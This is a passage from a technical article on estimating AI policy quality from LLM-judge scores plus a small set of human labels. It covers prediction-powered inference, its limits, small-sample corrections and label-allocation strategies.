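Their main theorem covers pass-or-fail evaluations. Let b be the share of the policy's outputs that humans accept. The judge also passes or fails each output, and its *agreement* is the share of outputs on which it gives the same verdict as the humans. The theorem assumes that

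0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b

In other words, the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy is. This comparison makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. For example, when a question has two possible answers, a judge can only grade the policy by working out the answer itself, so it grades correctly exactly as often as it answers correctly.

Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased estimator using only the n pairs of verdicts and the N extra judge verdicts has a lower variance than power-tuned PPI. The multiplier therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ²), and it remains to show that ρ² is at most one half. The following argument is a simplified version of one in their appendix.

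The judge's verdicts divide the outputs into a passed group and a failed group. Let r be the share of acceptable outputs in a group. The judge gives no further information about the outputs within a group, so the variance it leaves unexplained there is r(1 − r). The variance of all the human verdicts is b(1 − b), so

1 − ρ² = average of r(1 − r) / (b(1 − b))

where the average weights each group by its size.

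Now let m be the share of a group's outputs that go against its majority. If 80% of the passed outputs are acceptable, m is 20% for that group. Since m is never more than one half,

r(1 − r) = m(1 − m) ≥ m/2

The next step is to show that m averages at least 1 − b over the two groups. If most passed outputs are acceptable and most failed outputs are unacceptable, the outputs that differ from their group's majority are exactly the judge's mistakes. Their share is one minus the agreement, and by assumption this share is at least 1 − b. If most outputs are acceptable in both groups, the outputs that differ from the majority are exactly the unacceptable ones, so their share is 1 − b. In any other case, either b or the agreement would be below one half, which the assumption rules out.

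The average of r(1 − r) is therefore at least (1 − b)/2, and

1 − ρ² ≥ ((1 − b)/2) / (b(1 − b)) = 1/(2b)

The multiplier, 1/(1 − ρ²), is therefore at most 2b. Since b can't exceed 1, the multiplier can't exceed 2, and for most policies the limit is lower. It is 1.8 for a policy that is right 90% of the time and 1.32 for one that is right 66% of the time.

Few judges reach even this limit, because it also matters which mistakes they make. Suppose a policy gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and three judges each agree with the humans on 90 of the 100:

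| Judge | Right answers it fails | Wrong answers it passes | Bias (percentage points) | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 10 | 0 | −10 | 1.80 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 10 | +10 | 1.00 |

The strict judge has a large bias but is the most useful, since every answer it passes is right. The judge that passes everything agrees with the humans just as often but provides no information. Dorner and colleagues prove that no level of agreement short of 100% guarantees any savings in human labels, even when the judge has no bias. For example, a judge that passed 90% of these answers at random would have no bias and would agree with the humans 82% of the time, but it would save no labels.

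The savings are also very small when the judge and the policy make the same mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the policy correctly answers every question that the judge would, plus some others. Whenever the policy is wrong, the judge would choose the same wrong answer, so it marks the policy's answer as correct. Dorner and colleagues show that the multiplier is then at most 1.125.

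The correlations in three datasets give the best possible multiplier for real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the answers of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama-3-70B replaced the answer key. The multiplier was below 2, often far below, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the multiplier with GPT-4 as the judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the multiplier stayed below 2 even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

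These models date from 2023 and 2024. Judges have improved a lot since then, but so have the policies they evaluate, and the limit depends only on how good the judge is relative to the policy.

### When a judge can do better

The limit no longer applies once the judge makes fewer mistakes than the policy. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's error rate is a fraction ε of the policy's, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. If the policy is wrong on 20% of tasks and the judge on 5%, ε is one quarter and the multiplier is at most 8. The actual gain depends on the correlation.

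The simplest way to get such a judge is to use a stronger model to evaluate a weaker one. This is often possible, since many companies deploy small models to save money, but it doesn't help a developer whose new policy is the strongest model available.

Some tasks are also easier to check than to do. Factoring a large number is hard, but proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them. Dorner and colleagues mention this case, along with tasks with enough data to train a specialized evaluator. Giving the judge extra information should help for the same reason. A judge that is given a reference solution, or runs the policy's code against tests, can catch errors it would have made itself.

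Graded scores help less than one might expect. A score from 0 to 1 lets the judge show how sure it is instead of choosing between pass and fail. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, using the probability it gave to the policy's answer as the proxy score. The multiplier rose for every policy, but it stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were slightly weaker. It was slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

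They also proved a version of the limit for graded scores, at least for PPI. The judge's scores are first adjusted to match the true frequencies. If the judge then gives an output an 80% chance of being acceptable, that counts as 0.8 of an agreement if humans accept the output and 0.2 if they don't. The limit of 2 applies if the judge's average agreement is no higher than b. The chatbot team's judge had a multiplier of 1.92 on a policy with 66% acceptable outputs, well above 1.32, the maximum under the proof for a judge no better than the policy. This judge must therefore be better at recognizing acceptable answers than the chatbot is at writing them.

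The condition is hardest to avoid when failures are rare. If a policy passes 99% of a safety test, a judge that is wrong about 2% of the outputs is less accurate than the policy in the theorem's sense, however capable the judge is, so the multiplier is below 2. The judge can save more than half of the labels only if it makes mistakes less often than the policy fails.

The theorem also doesn't cover policies that are wrong more than half the time, or human ratings on a scale such as 0 to 100. It assumes that humans label a simple random sample, so a better way of choosing which outputs to label could save somewhat more labels.

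### Measured gains with AI judges

Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, tested estimation with few labels on search results for online shopping. They estimated the average share of a query's top four results that were relevant. They used a public Amazon dataset with human relevance labels for all queries, so they knew the true answer, 89.73%. They kept the labels of only 30 queries and used a judge's scores for 60,000 others. To measure the standard error, they repeated this with 50 different sets of labelled queries.

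| Proxy | Standard error (points) | Multiplier | Cost of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (labels only) | 4.45 | 1 | – |
| Jina Turbo | 4.26 | 1.09 | under $5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 1.33 | $79 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 1.62 | $946 |

The multipliers are the squared ratios of the standard errors. Sonnet's scores reduced the standard error by 21%, as much as labelling another 18 or 19 queries would have. The scores cost $946, or about $51 for each query saved, so labelling more queries would probably have been cheaper. But 60,000 scores were far more than necessary. By the formula, a pool of 3,000 would have given a multiplier of 1.61 instead of 1.62 at one twentieth of the cost, or less than $3 per query saved.

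These numbers are rough, since a standard error estimated from 50 repetitions can easily be off by 10%. In a separate comparison of pool sizes in the same paper, Sonnet's standard error is 4.45 with 60,000 scores, which would mean no gain, and 3.45 with only 300. The table above agrees with what theory predicts for a judge with a ρ² of about 0.4, but it is weak evidence for the exact size of the gain because the pool-size comparison conflicts with it.

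Divekar and Majumder also used the method at an Indian shopping service, where many customers type Hindi words in Latin script. They compared two ways of rewriting these queries to improve search results. Experts spent two hours labelling results for 100 queries, and Sonnet judged 8,400 more. By the top-four measure, the simpler rewriting method did better than the more elaborate one, and both beat the existing search. A live experiment later confirmed this order: daily sales rose 4.07% with the simpler method and 1.74% with the other. But the 100 labelled queries alone had given the same order, so this result doesn't show that the judge was needed.

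Simulations allow a more systematic test, because the researcher can set the judge's quality. Arawjo ran them for *evalstats*, a Python package for analyzing AI evaluations. He simulated 1,000 scored outputs and measured how often a PPI-corrected test detected a real difference. He then calculated how many times as many labels a labels-only test would have needed to detect it equally often. At a ρ² of 0.4, the average multiplier was 1.57 and the lowest was 1.36. At 0.6, the multiplier was about 2.3. At 0.2, it was 1.06 in the least favorable setting.

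Arawjo concludes from this that a team should aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and that a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to be worth using. These rules of thumb are sensible for typical costs, but the price of a label matters just as much as ρ². With 200 labels from oncologists, a ρ² of 0.2 could save up to $6,250. With labels at 8.3 cents, even a ρ² of 0.4 would save only about $11. The number of labels matters too, and Arawjo points out that with 30 labels among 300 scored outputs, a ρ² of 0.4 is worth only about 17 extra labels.

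The team also has to know its judge's ρ², which a small sample estimates imprecisely. If the correlation is 0.7 in a sample of 30 labels, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.85, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.5. With 200 labels and the same correlation, the multiplier's range is about 1.6 to 2.4.

### Why high agreement does not justify testing raw scores

In Arawjo's essay study, described earlier, a significance test on raw judge scores gave a false finding even though the judge agreed well with human raters. He also simulated such tests on groups of equally good outputs, so every significant difference was a *false positive*. A sound test at the usual threshold gives false positives 5% of the time.

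His measure of agreement for pass-or-fail scores was *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for a judge that passes everything and 1 for a perfect judge. By a widely used convention, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement and anything higher as "almost perfect". But in one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 gave false positives about 37% of the time.

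For example, suppose humans would accept 70% of the outputs from each of two policies. For every 100 outputs from the old policy, the judge fails 4 acceptable ones and passes 4 unacceptable ones, so it passes 70. The new policy writes more confidently, which makes the judge more likely to pass its outputs. For every 100 of these, the judge fails only 2 acceptable ones and passes 6 unacceptable ones, so it passes 74. The judge agrees with the humans on 92% of the outputs from each policy, and its kappa over both is 0.81.

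The judge's scores are nevertheless 4 points higher for the new policy. If the team tests 250 outputs per policy, it will find a significant difference about 17% of the time. With 1,000 outputs per policy this rises to about 51%, and with 4,000 to about 98%. More judge scores make the false finding more likely because they reduce the noise but not the 4-point error. The false-positive rate for a given kappa therefore depends on how much the judge's bias differs between the policies and on how many outputs the team scores.

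For ratings on a scale, higher agreement between a judge and humans can come with more false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most common when the usual agreement measures were between about 0.80 and 0.90, and the rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with the same bias but fewer random errors agrees better with the humans and also makes the test more sensitive to that bias.

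PPI avoids the problem because it estimates the bias of each policy's scores from that policy's own labels. Arawjo built PPI versions of nine standard tests and ran each on 2,046 simulated settings with no real difference. The false positive rate stayed close to 5%, even with strongly biased judges, as long as the labelled outputs were a random sample.

He found the same on the real student essays. He drew 300 random samples of 30 human-rated essays per topic. The typical kappa (in a version for graded scores) was 0.63. The PPI test found a significant difference in 15 of the 300 samples, or 5%. With a ρ² of 0.42, adding the judges' scores made the 30 human ratings per topic as precise as about 47 human ratings alone.

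Subtracting the estimated bias from every judge score and then treating the adjusted scores as human labels understates the standard error. If the chatbot team subtracted 0.09 from all 10,000 scores in its pool, it would get the right estimate, 0.69. But if it then calculated the standard error from the spread of those scores, it would get 0.003 instead of 0.024. Its interval would be one-eighth as wide as it should be, because it would ignore the uncertainty in the 0.09, which comes from only 200 labels.

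## Keeping the interval valid with few labels

With power tuning, the team has to estimate both λ and the bias from the same labels. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write in *PPI++* that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". This guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning it holds in the limit as the number of labels grows. The chatbot team is close to that limit with 200 labels. If it had only 20, it would need a judge's help more, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

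### The correlation a small sample needs

Mani and colleagues calculated the exact variance of the power-tuned estimate for any number of labels. The result is simplest when gold labels and proxy scores follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution and the pool is very large:

variance = (Var(Y)/n) × (n − (n − 2)ρ²) / (n − 1)

If the team knew the best λ in advance, the last factor would be 1 − ρ². The power-tuned estimate beats the labels-only estimate when the factor is below 1, which requires

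ρ² > 1/(n − 2)

The correlation must therefore exceed 1/√(n − 2). *Cross-fitting*, a remedy explained below, estimates λ from half of the labels at a time. This replaces n with n/2 in the last factor, which raises the minimum correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Labels | Minimum correlation | Minimum with cross-fitting | Multiplier at a correlation of 0.7 | Multiplier with cross-fitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
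| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.93 | 1.90 |

At a correlation of 0.7, the large-sample multiplier is 1.96, so a good judge loses a noticeable part of its value with 20 labels. A judge whose scores are pure noise does little harm. The variance is then Var(Y)/(n − 1), so 20 labels give the precision of 19 labels used without the judge, or 18 with cross-fitting.

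With real data, it can take more labels to see a gain than the normal formula predicts. Mani and colleagues repeatedly drew small labelled samples from a protein dataset, using predictions from the structure-prediction program AlphaFold as the proxy. The correlation was 0.81, for which the formula predicts a gain from 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting. The power-tuned estimate actually needed at least 10 labels to beat the labels-only estimate, and the cross-fitted version needed at least 20. When they added noise to the predictions to weaken the correlation, the gain required more labels.

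Their general formula, which covers such cases, compares the gain from the covariance between Y and F with the error in estimating that covariance. If the expected squared error is larger than the squared covariance, the cross-fitted estimate is worse than using the labels alone. For a judge that only passes or fails outputs, the team can do this calculation before labelling anything, by guessing how many outputs the judge passes and how often each verdict is right. In one worked example, no method was best for every plausible judge with 20 labels, but power tuning was best for all of them with 50.

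Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, also found that PPI++ can do worse than using the labels alone when labels are scarce. They explain that λ is essentially the slope of a regression line, and a slope estimated from a few points can be far off by chance. They propose two remedies, which replace ordinary regression with more robust kinds.

### Why the interval comes out too narrow

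Using the same labels for λ and for the average also introduces a bias. Suppose a judge passes 90% of outputs, and humans accept 90% of those it passes and 30% of those it fails. The best λ is 0.6. In about 12% of samples of 20, the judge passes every output, so its scores don't vary and the estimated λ is 0. The sample average then gets no correction, but it should be corrected downward because such a sample probably contains too many good outputs. Samples with unusually many failures have a large λ and get a large upward correction. The estimate is therefore too high on average.

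Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of 0.024 in this example, about a third of the standard error. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of labels. With 200 labels it is 0.0024, about a tenth of the standard error, which is also smaller.

The more serious problem is that the interval can be too narrow. Power tuning picks the λ that minimizes the estimated variance on the labelled outputs, and the usual interval is then calculated as if that minimum were the true variance. Mani and colleagues prove that this calculated variance is always lower than the one for the labels alone, even when the true variance is higher, so a narrower interval is not evidence that the judge helped. With 20 labels and random judge scores, the calculated variance is about 5% lower on average, and the true variance is about 5% higher if the data are normal.

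On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only 87% of the time.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting keeps the labels that determine λ apart from the labels it is applied to. With 20 labelled outputs and the chatbot team's pool average of 0.78, it could go as follows:

1. Split the labelled outputs at random into halves A and B.
2. Estimate λ from half A. Suppose it is 0.8.
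3. Apply this λ to half B. If B's ratings average 0.60 and its judge scores 0.74, B's estimate is 0.60 + 0.8 × (0.78 − 0.74) = 0.632.
4. Swap the halves. If B gives a λ of 1.3, and A's ratings average 0.70 and its judge scores 0.76, A's estimate is 0.70 + 1.3 × (0.78 − 0.76) = 0.726.
5. Average the two estimates, which gives 0.679.

Because the λ used in each half doesn't depend on that half's labels, both estimates and their average are unbiased. For the interval, the team measures the spread of Y − λF in each half using the λ fitted on the other half, which removes the artificial reduction in spread.

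In the AlphaFold tests, cross-fitted intervals contained the truth about as often as labels-only intervals, and they widened when the predictions got worse. But the ordinary version usually had a smaller error because it estimated λ from all the labels. Cross-fitting is worth using for the interval, but a team that needs only a point estimate can do without it.

### Fixing or shrinking λ

The team can avoid the problem by fixing λ before it sees the labels. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and every label goes towards the average. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found evidence for this choice using 72 tasks, each measuring how much a chatbot's answers to 186 election questions changed with the race or party the user mentioned. To have a known truth, they used gpt-5-mini's ratings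 as gold labels and gpt-4o-mini's as the proxy. With only 20 to 40 labels per task, power tuning made the intervals miss the truth too often. Fixing λ at 1 improved the coverage of every method they tried.

A team that uses a fixed λ needs some idea of the judge's quality and scale. Setting λ to 1 reduces the variance only if the best value is above 0.5. A λ of 0.5 is a safer guess because it helps whenever the best value is above 0.25. In the chatbot example, it would still achieve about 70% of the possible variance reduction. The team can also choose λ using labels from an earlier pilot.

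Evalstats, Arawjo's package, takes a middle course. It calculates λ from the labels, limits it to between 0 and 1, and then shrinks it towards a target τ:

λ used = w × estimated λ + (1 − w) × τ, where w = n/(n + 20)

To find τ, the program draws 800 random resamples of the labelled outputs, recalculates λ on each, and takes the share of results that are at least 0.5. Plain PPI helps only when λ is above 0.5, so τ is roughly the level of confidence that plain PPI would help. With 20 labels, an estimated λ of 0.6 and a τ of 0.7, the λ used is 0.65. With 200 labels, w is 0.91, so τ has little effect.

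Arawjo first tried fixed targets. Shrinking towards 1 made using a poor judge worse than using no judge. Shrinking towards 0 made too little use of good judges, and did badly when the labelled outputs were not a random sample. The estimated target avoids both problems, though with a very good judge it can detect slightly fewer real differences than ordinary PPI++.

Evalstats also widens the interval to allow for the error in λ. This error moves the estimate by the size of the error multiplied by the gap between the judge's two averages. In the chatbot example the gap is 0.03, so an error of 0.3 in λ moves the estimate by only 0.009.

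A large gap is a warning sign because random labelling rarely produces one. For averages of numeric ratings, evalstats moves λ back towards 1 as the gap grows, reaching the halfway point when the gap is two standard errors. The chatbot team's gap of 1.4 standard errors is unremarkable.

In Arawjo's comparison, cross-fitting kept false positives slightly closer to 5% under random labelling, but its intervals were wider and it was much more fragile when labelling was not random. Arawjo's method limits λ to between 0 and 1, so the judge must use about the same scale as the humans and score in the same direction. If the judge scores from 0 to 100 and the labels run from 0 to 1, the best λ is about 0.01, so τ would be 0 and the program would discard much of the judge's information.

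### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analysis describes each unknown quantity with a probability distribution that combines a prior (what the analyst assumes beforehand) with the data. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) does this for the judge's pool average and the rectifier. A computer draws 10,000 values from each distribution, adds them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the sums as the interval.

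For plain PPI with the weak priors that Hofer and colleagues use, the result is virtually identical to the usual interval. A Bayesian label therefore gives no protection against small samples by itself. The advantage of the approach is that it makes other estimates easy to build, such as one for a judge that only passes or fails outputs:

estimate = share passed × acceptance among passed outputs + share failed × acceptance among failed outputs

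The estimate takes the shares of outputs the judge passes and fails from the pool, and the human acceptance rate in each group from the labelled sample. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the pool. Among 20 labelled outputs, humans accept 16 of the 18 it passed and 1 of the 2 it failed. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. Hofer and colleagues found that such estimates improve substantially on plain PPI when judges give coarse, poorly calibrated verdicts.

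The distributions for the shares and rates stay between 0 and 1, so the interval does too. But the prior can matter when there are few labels. The standard weak prior for a proportion, the *Jeffreys prior*, acts like one extra output that is half accepted and half rejected. Its effect is negligible with 18 labels, but with 2 it supplies a third of the information.

### Borrowing from other tasks

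A team that evaluates many things at once, such as 50 categories of prompts with 20 labels each, can use all the categories to improve the estimate for each one. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, first compute the power-tuned estimate for each category and then pull it towards the judge's own average there:

final estimate = v × power-tuned estimate + (1 − v) × judge's pool average

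where v = ω/(ω + variance of the power-tuned estimate). The number ω is the same for every category, and the method chooses it to minimize the estimated total error. It is roughly the judge's typical squared bias. If the judge is typically off by 0.09, ω is about 0.008. With 20 labels and a correlation of 0.7, v is then about 0.59, and a power-tuned estimate of 0.693 with a judge average of 0.78 becomes 0.729.

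This method deliberately reintroduces some of the proxy's bias to reduce noise. On Amazon reviews, it reduced the mean squared error of power-tuned PPI by 20% with an off-the-shelf language model as the proxy and by 48% with one trained for the task. But even with the task-trained proxy, the estimate was further from the truth than the labels-only average in about 19% of cases.

Li and Ignatiadis assume that the categories are like random draws from a larger population, so the judge's errors in some categories help predict its errors in others. The guarantee covers only the average error across all categories, so the estimate for a category in which the judge is unusually biased can be poor, and an ordinary confidence interval around that estimate would not account for this.

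For each task, Emmenegger and colleagues use the labels from all the other tasks to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected human ratings. They then treat the converted scores as the proxy and correct them with the task's own labels, as in plain PPI. If the curve fits the task poorly, the interval is wider but still valid, because the correction removes the bias.

Fitting a curve helps only if the relationship between judge scores and human ratings is curved, because power tuning already allows for any straight-line conversion. In the test that used gpt-5-mini as the truth, the curve gave the lowest error and the narrowest intervals. It also narrowed the intervals in a study with 14,400 human ratings, but nobody can check their coverage because the true averages are unknown.

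### How many labels are enough

Evalstats reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each policy being compared. He bases the minimum of 15 on his simulations, where it was hardest at that size to control false positives without missing real differences, and on Eyre and Madras's finding that PPI can do worse than the labels alone when there are very few labels. The target of 30 fits the shrinkage formula, which by then gives the team's own estimate of λ 60% of the weight.

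Nothing changes abruptly at either number, and Arawjo calls the floor only loosely informed by the simulations. For normal data, the minimum correlation is 0.28 with 15 labels and 0.19 with 30. Any judge worth using exceeds both, so the floor mainly protects the interval.

A valid interval may still be too wide to be useful. With 30 yes-or-no ratings and a judge like the chatbot team's, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

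### A judge tuned on the labelled outputs

All of these methods assume that the judge was chosen without using the labelled sample. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the judge, each with different instructions. Each version agrees with humans on 80% of outputs, but they make different mistakes. On 30 labelled outputs, the best of the ten will agree about 90% of the time by luck. If the team keeps that version and reuses the 30 labels for PPI, it will count half as many disagreements as it should, and its interval will be about 30% too narrow. The problem shows up when the team labels new outputs and agreement falls back to 80%.

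Arawjo recommends a separate tuning set. The team can split it off at random before anyone looks at the data, or collect it in a pilot. If the judge then correlates too weakly with the study's labels, the team can drop the judge, or improve it and check it on other held-out labels.

When a computer fits the judge automatically, the team can safely reuse the labels by splitting them into parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the others. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (Lee and Kim, 2026) scores the pool with either the average of these models or one model fitted to all the labels. It also derives a variance correction for one type of model fitted once to all the labels, but other types would need their own corrections. Neither remedy works when an engineer has already read all 30 ratings, because the engineer can't forget them when writing the next set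 of instructions.

### Perfect agreement and rates near 0 or 1

If the judge and the humans agree on all 30 labelled outputs, every difference Y − F is zero. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then also zero, so the formula gives the same interval as it would for a perfect judge. With 10,000 outputs in the pool and a pass rate of 78%, the margin of error would be only 0.8 points. But a judge that is wrong about 5% of all outputs has a 21% chance of agreeing with the humans on all 30 labelled ones. If its mistakes are all passes that should have been fails, the estimate is 5 points too high.

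Evalstats did not guard against this when Arawjo described it. As a stopgap, he suggests adding two invented items to the labelled sample for each policy, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. These items leave the estimated bias at zero but raise the margin to about 9 points, which is much more realistic for 30 labels. Anyone who adds them should report it.

Very high or low success rates cause the same trouble even without a judge. For yes-or-no data, the usual interval is called the *Wald interval*. If 2% of outputs are unacceptable, a sample of 15 contains none of them 74% of the time. The interval then runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true success rate of 98%. In less extreme samples, the interval can extend below 0% or above 100%.

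In Arawjo's simulations, Wald intervals tended to be too narrow for small samples. Over a range of success rates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 labels and 91% with 100. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, did no better with 15 labels. Hofer and colleagues, by contrast, describe the Wald interval as conservative, tending to be too wide.

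The *Wilson interval*, which works out which true rates are compatible with the observed one, had a coverage of about 95% at every sample size. For 30 acceptable outputs out of 30 it runs from 89% to 100%. Evalstats uses a version of it with the PPI correction. (Failures that are both rare and severe need more than a better interval, because a small sample may contain none.)

### Several outputs per prompt

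If the 200 labelled outputs answer only 50 prompts, four outputs per prompt, the judge's mistakes may repeat within a prompt, because a judge that misinterprets a question is likely to misjudge all four answers. The variance then depends on how strongly the differences Y − λF are correlated within a prompt. If that correlation is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what the formula for independent outputs gives, and the interval should be 58% wider.

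The error can be much larger. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested PPI++ on broadcast frames, where frames from the same broadcast are very similar. Intervals that treated the frames as independent were between a third and a sixth of the proper width, and contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of repetitions.

The remedy is to treat each prompt as one observation. If every prompt has the same number of outputs, the team averages Y − λF within each of the 50 prompts and calculates the standard error from the spread of the 50 averages. A large difference between this standard error and the usual one shows that the outputs were not independent. The team also has to keep all of a prompt's outputs in the same half when it cross-fits.

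On the broadcast frames, intervals of this kind contained the truth 93% to 95% of the time in every setting except the one with the fewest labelled broadcasts. Coverage there was 88%, compared with 90% for intervals built from the labels alone. A team with 30 labels from 5 prompts is therefore in a much weaker position than one with 30 labels from 30 prompts, and should count prompts rather than outputs when checking whether it has enough data.

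## Choosing which outputs humans label

So far, every output has had the same chance of getting a human rating. This wastes ratings if the judge is nearly always right about short factual answers and often wrong about long ones, because rating a long answer reveals more about the judge's errors. The team can label long answers more often, as long as it knows each output's chance of selection and corrects for it. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to set these chances from a model's uncertainty.

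### The active estimator

The *labelling probability* π(x) is the chance that output x goes to a human. The team sets it before seeing the rating, using anything else it knows about the output. It then makes an independent random draw for each output and records the result as ξ, which is 1 if the output gets a label and 0 if it doesn't. Over all T scored outputs,

active estimate = average of [F + (Y − F) × ξ/π(x)]

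Every output contributes its judge score, and a labelled output also contributes the judge's error divided by π(x), as in the missing-data estimator described earlier. To get the standard error for the interval, the team computes the bracket for every output and divides the standard deviation of the T results by √T.

The estimate is unbiased because ξ equals 1 with probability π(x), so ξ/π(x) averages to 1 for every output. The average of the bracket is therefore E[F] + E[Y − F] = E[Y]. This requires π(x) to be above zero wherever the judge might be wrong, because human labels can't correct the score of an output that has no chance of being labelled.

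To find the variance, rewrite the bracket as

Y + (Y − F) × (ξ/π(x) − 1)

The last factor averages to zero for every output and has a variance of 1/π(x) − 1. Hence

variance = (1/T) × (Var(Y) + E[(Y − F)² × (1/π(x) − 1)])

The first term is the sampling error that would remain if humans rated all T outputs. The second is the error added by labelling only some of them.

If every output has the same labelling probability, n/T, the correction becomes the rectifier, and the estimate is plain PPI with the labelled outputs included in the pool.

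Some outputs should get a higher probability than others if the judge's errors are uneven. Write e(x)² for the judge's expected squared error on outputs like x. Only the average of e(x)²/π(x) depends on the team's choice, and the average of π(x) is fixed at n/T by the budget. A small increase in π(x) lowers e(x)²/π(x) at a rate of e(x)²/π(x)². If this rate were higher for one output than for another, the team could lower the variance by moving some probability from the second to the first. At the best choice all the rates are equal, so π(x) is proportional to e(x), the square root of the expected squared error:

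best π(x) = (n/T) × e(x) / (average of e(x))

(If this comes out above 1 for some outputs, the team labels all of those and spreads the rest of the budget over the others.)

Suppose the chatbot team has a judge whose typical error e(x) is 0.1 on 80% of the team's 10,200 outputs (the easy ones) and 0.5 on the other 20% (the hard ones), for an average of 0.18. With 200 labels, each easy output has a 1.1% chance of being labelled and each hard one 5.4%, so about 89 labels go to easy outputs and 111 to hard ones. Random sampling would have split them about 160 to 40. The standard error falls from 0.0175 to 0.0134, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 358 labels chosen at random.

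The gain over uniform sampling depends on how much the judge's reliability varies across outputs. With uniform sampling, the average of e(x)²/π(x) is T/n times the average of e(x)². The best rule reduces it to T/n times the square of the average of e(x). These two values are equal if the judge is equally unreliable on every output, however large its errors are.

### Estimating the judge's errors, and what it saves

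The team doesn't know e(x), so it needs a substitute. For numeric labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict the size of the error, |Y − F|. The team should train this second model on different data than the first, or it will underestimate the errors.

For yes-or-no labels, the paper's rule sets π(x) in proportion to the smaller of the two probabilities that the judge assigns. This probability is 0.01 for an output that the judge gives a 99% chance of being acceptable, and 0.25 for one that it gives 75%. If the judge reports only a verdict and its probabilities are accurate, the smaller probability equals the verdict's expected squared error, and the formula calls for the square root of that error. The paper's rule therefore relies on the judge's confidence more heavily than the theory recommends. It labels the confident output one twenty-fifth as often as the other,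 when the formula calls for one fifth as often.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on three datasets, none of them about language models. They measured how many labels it saved for intervals of equal width:

| Quantity estimated | Saved compared with labels only | Saved compared with PPI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of Biden's post-election messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's post-election messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
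| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

Most of the reduction in labels in the first column comes from the predictions. If an estimate needs 100 labels without predictions and 15 with active sampling, and PPI needs a third more than active sampling, then PPI needs 20. Choosing what to label saved only five more labels. That choice mattered much more for the income question, where the model's errors probably varied a lot from person to person.

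Active sampling can also do worse than PPI. This happened when the approval model was trained on only 10 examples, because the model's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Retraining the model after every 100 new labels fixed this, and active sampling then needed 30–35% fewer labels than PPI. The estimate stays valid during retraining as long as each prediction and each labelling probability depend only on labels collected earlier.

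### Stratified sampling

A simpler method divides the outputs into groups, or *strata*, and chooses a number of labels for each. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use the judge's scores to form the groups:

1. Sort all the outputs by judge score and cut the list into ten strata of equal size. If the judge gives only a few different grades, make each grade a stratum.
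2. Decide how many labels each stratum gets, and draw that many of its outputs at random.
3. Compute the power-tuned estimate within each stratum, with a separate λ for each.
4. Average the ten estimates, weighting each by its stratum's share of all outputs.

The weights in the last step correct for any unequal labelling. The separate λs let the team rely on the judge's scores only where they are informative.

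The simplest allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. A simple random sample might include too many low-scoring outputs by chance. Proportional allocation prevents this, so differences between strata no longer add to the error. Fisch and colleagues prove that in large samples, with the same λ throughout, the variance is never higher than that of PPI++. The two variances are equal only if neither the average gold label nor the average proxy score differs between strata.

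The team can do better by putting more labels where ratings are hard to predict. The best number for a stratum is proportional to its share of the outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of Y − λF within it. Here is an example with three strata and no correction (λ = 0), so that only the spread of human ratings matters:

| Judge's score | Share of outputs | Acceptable | Standard deviation | Labels, proportional | Labels, best |
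| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 40 | 46 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 0.49 | 60 | 85 |
| High | 50% | 94% | 0.24 | 100 | 69 |

The overall acceptance rate is 69%. Estimating it from a simple random sample of 200 labels gives a standard error of 0.0327. Proportional stratification lowers the standard error to 0.0257, and the best allocation lowers it to 0.0244.

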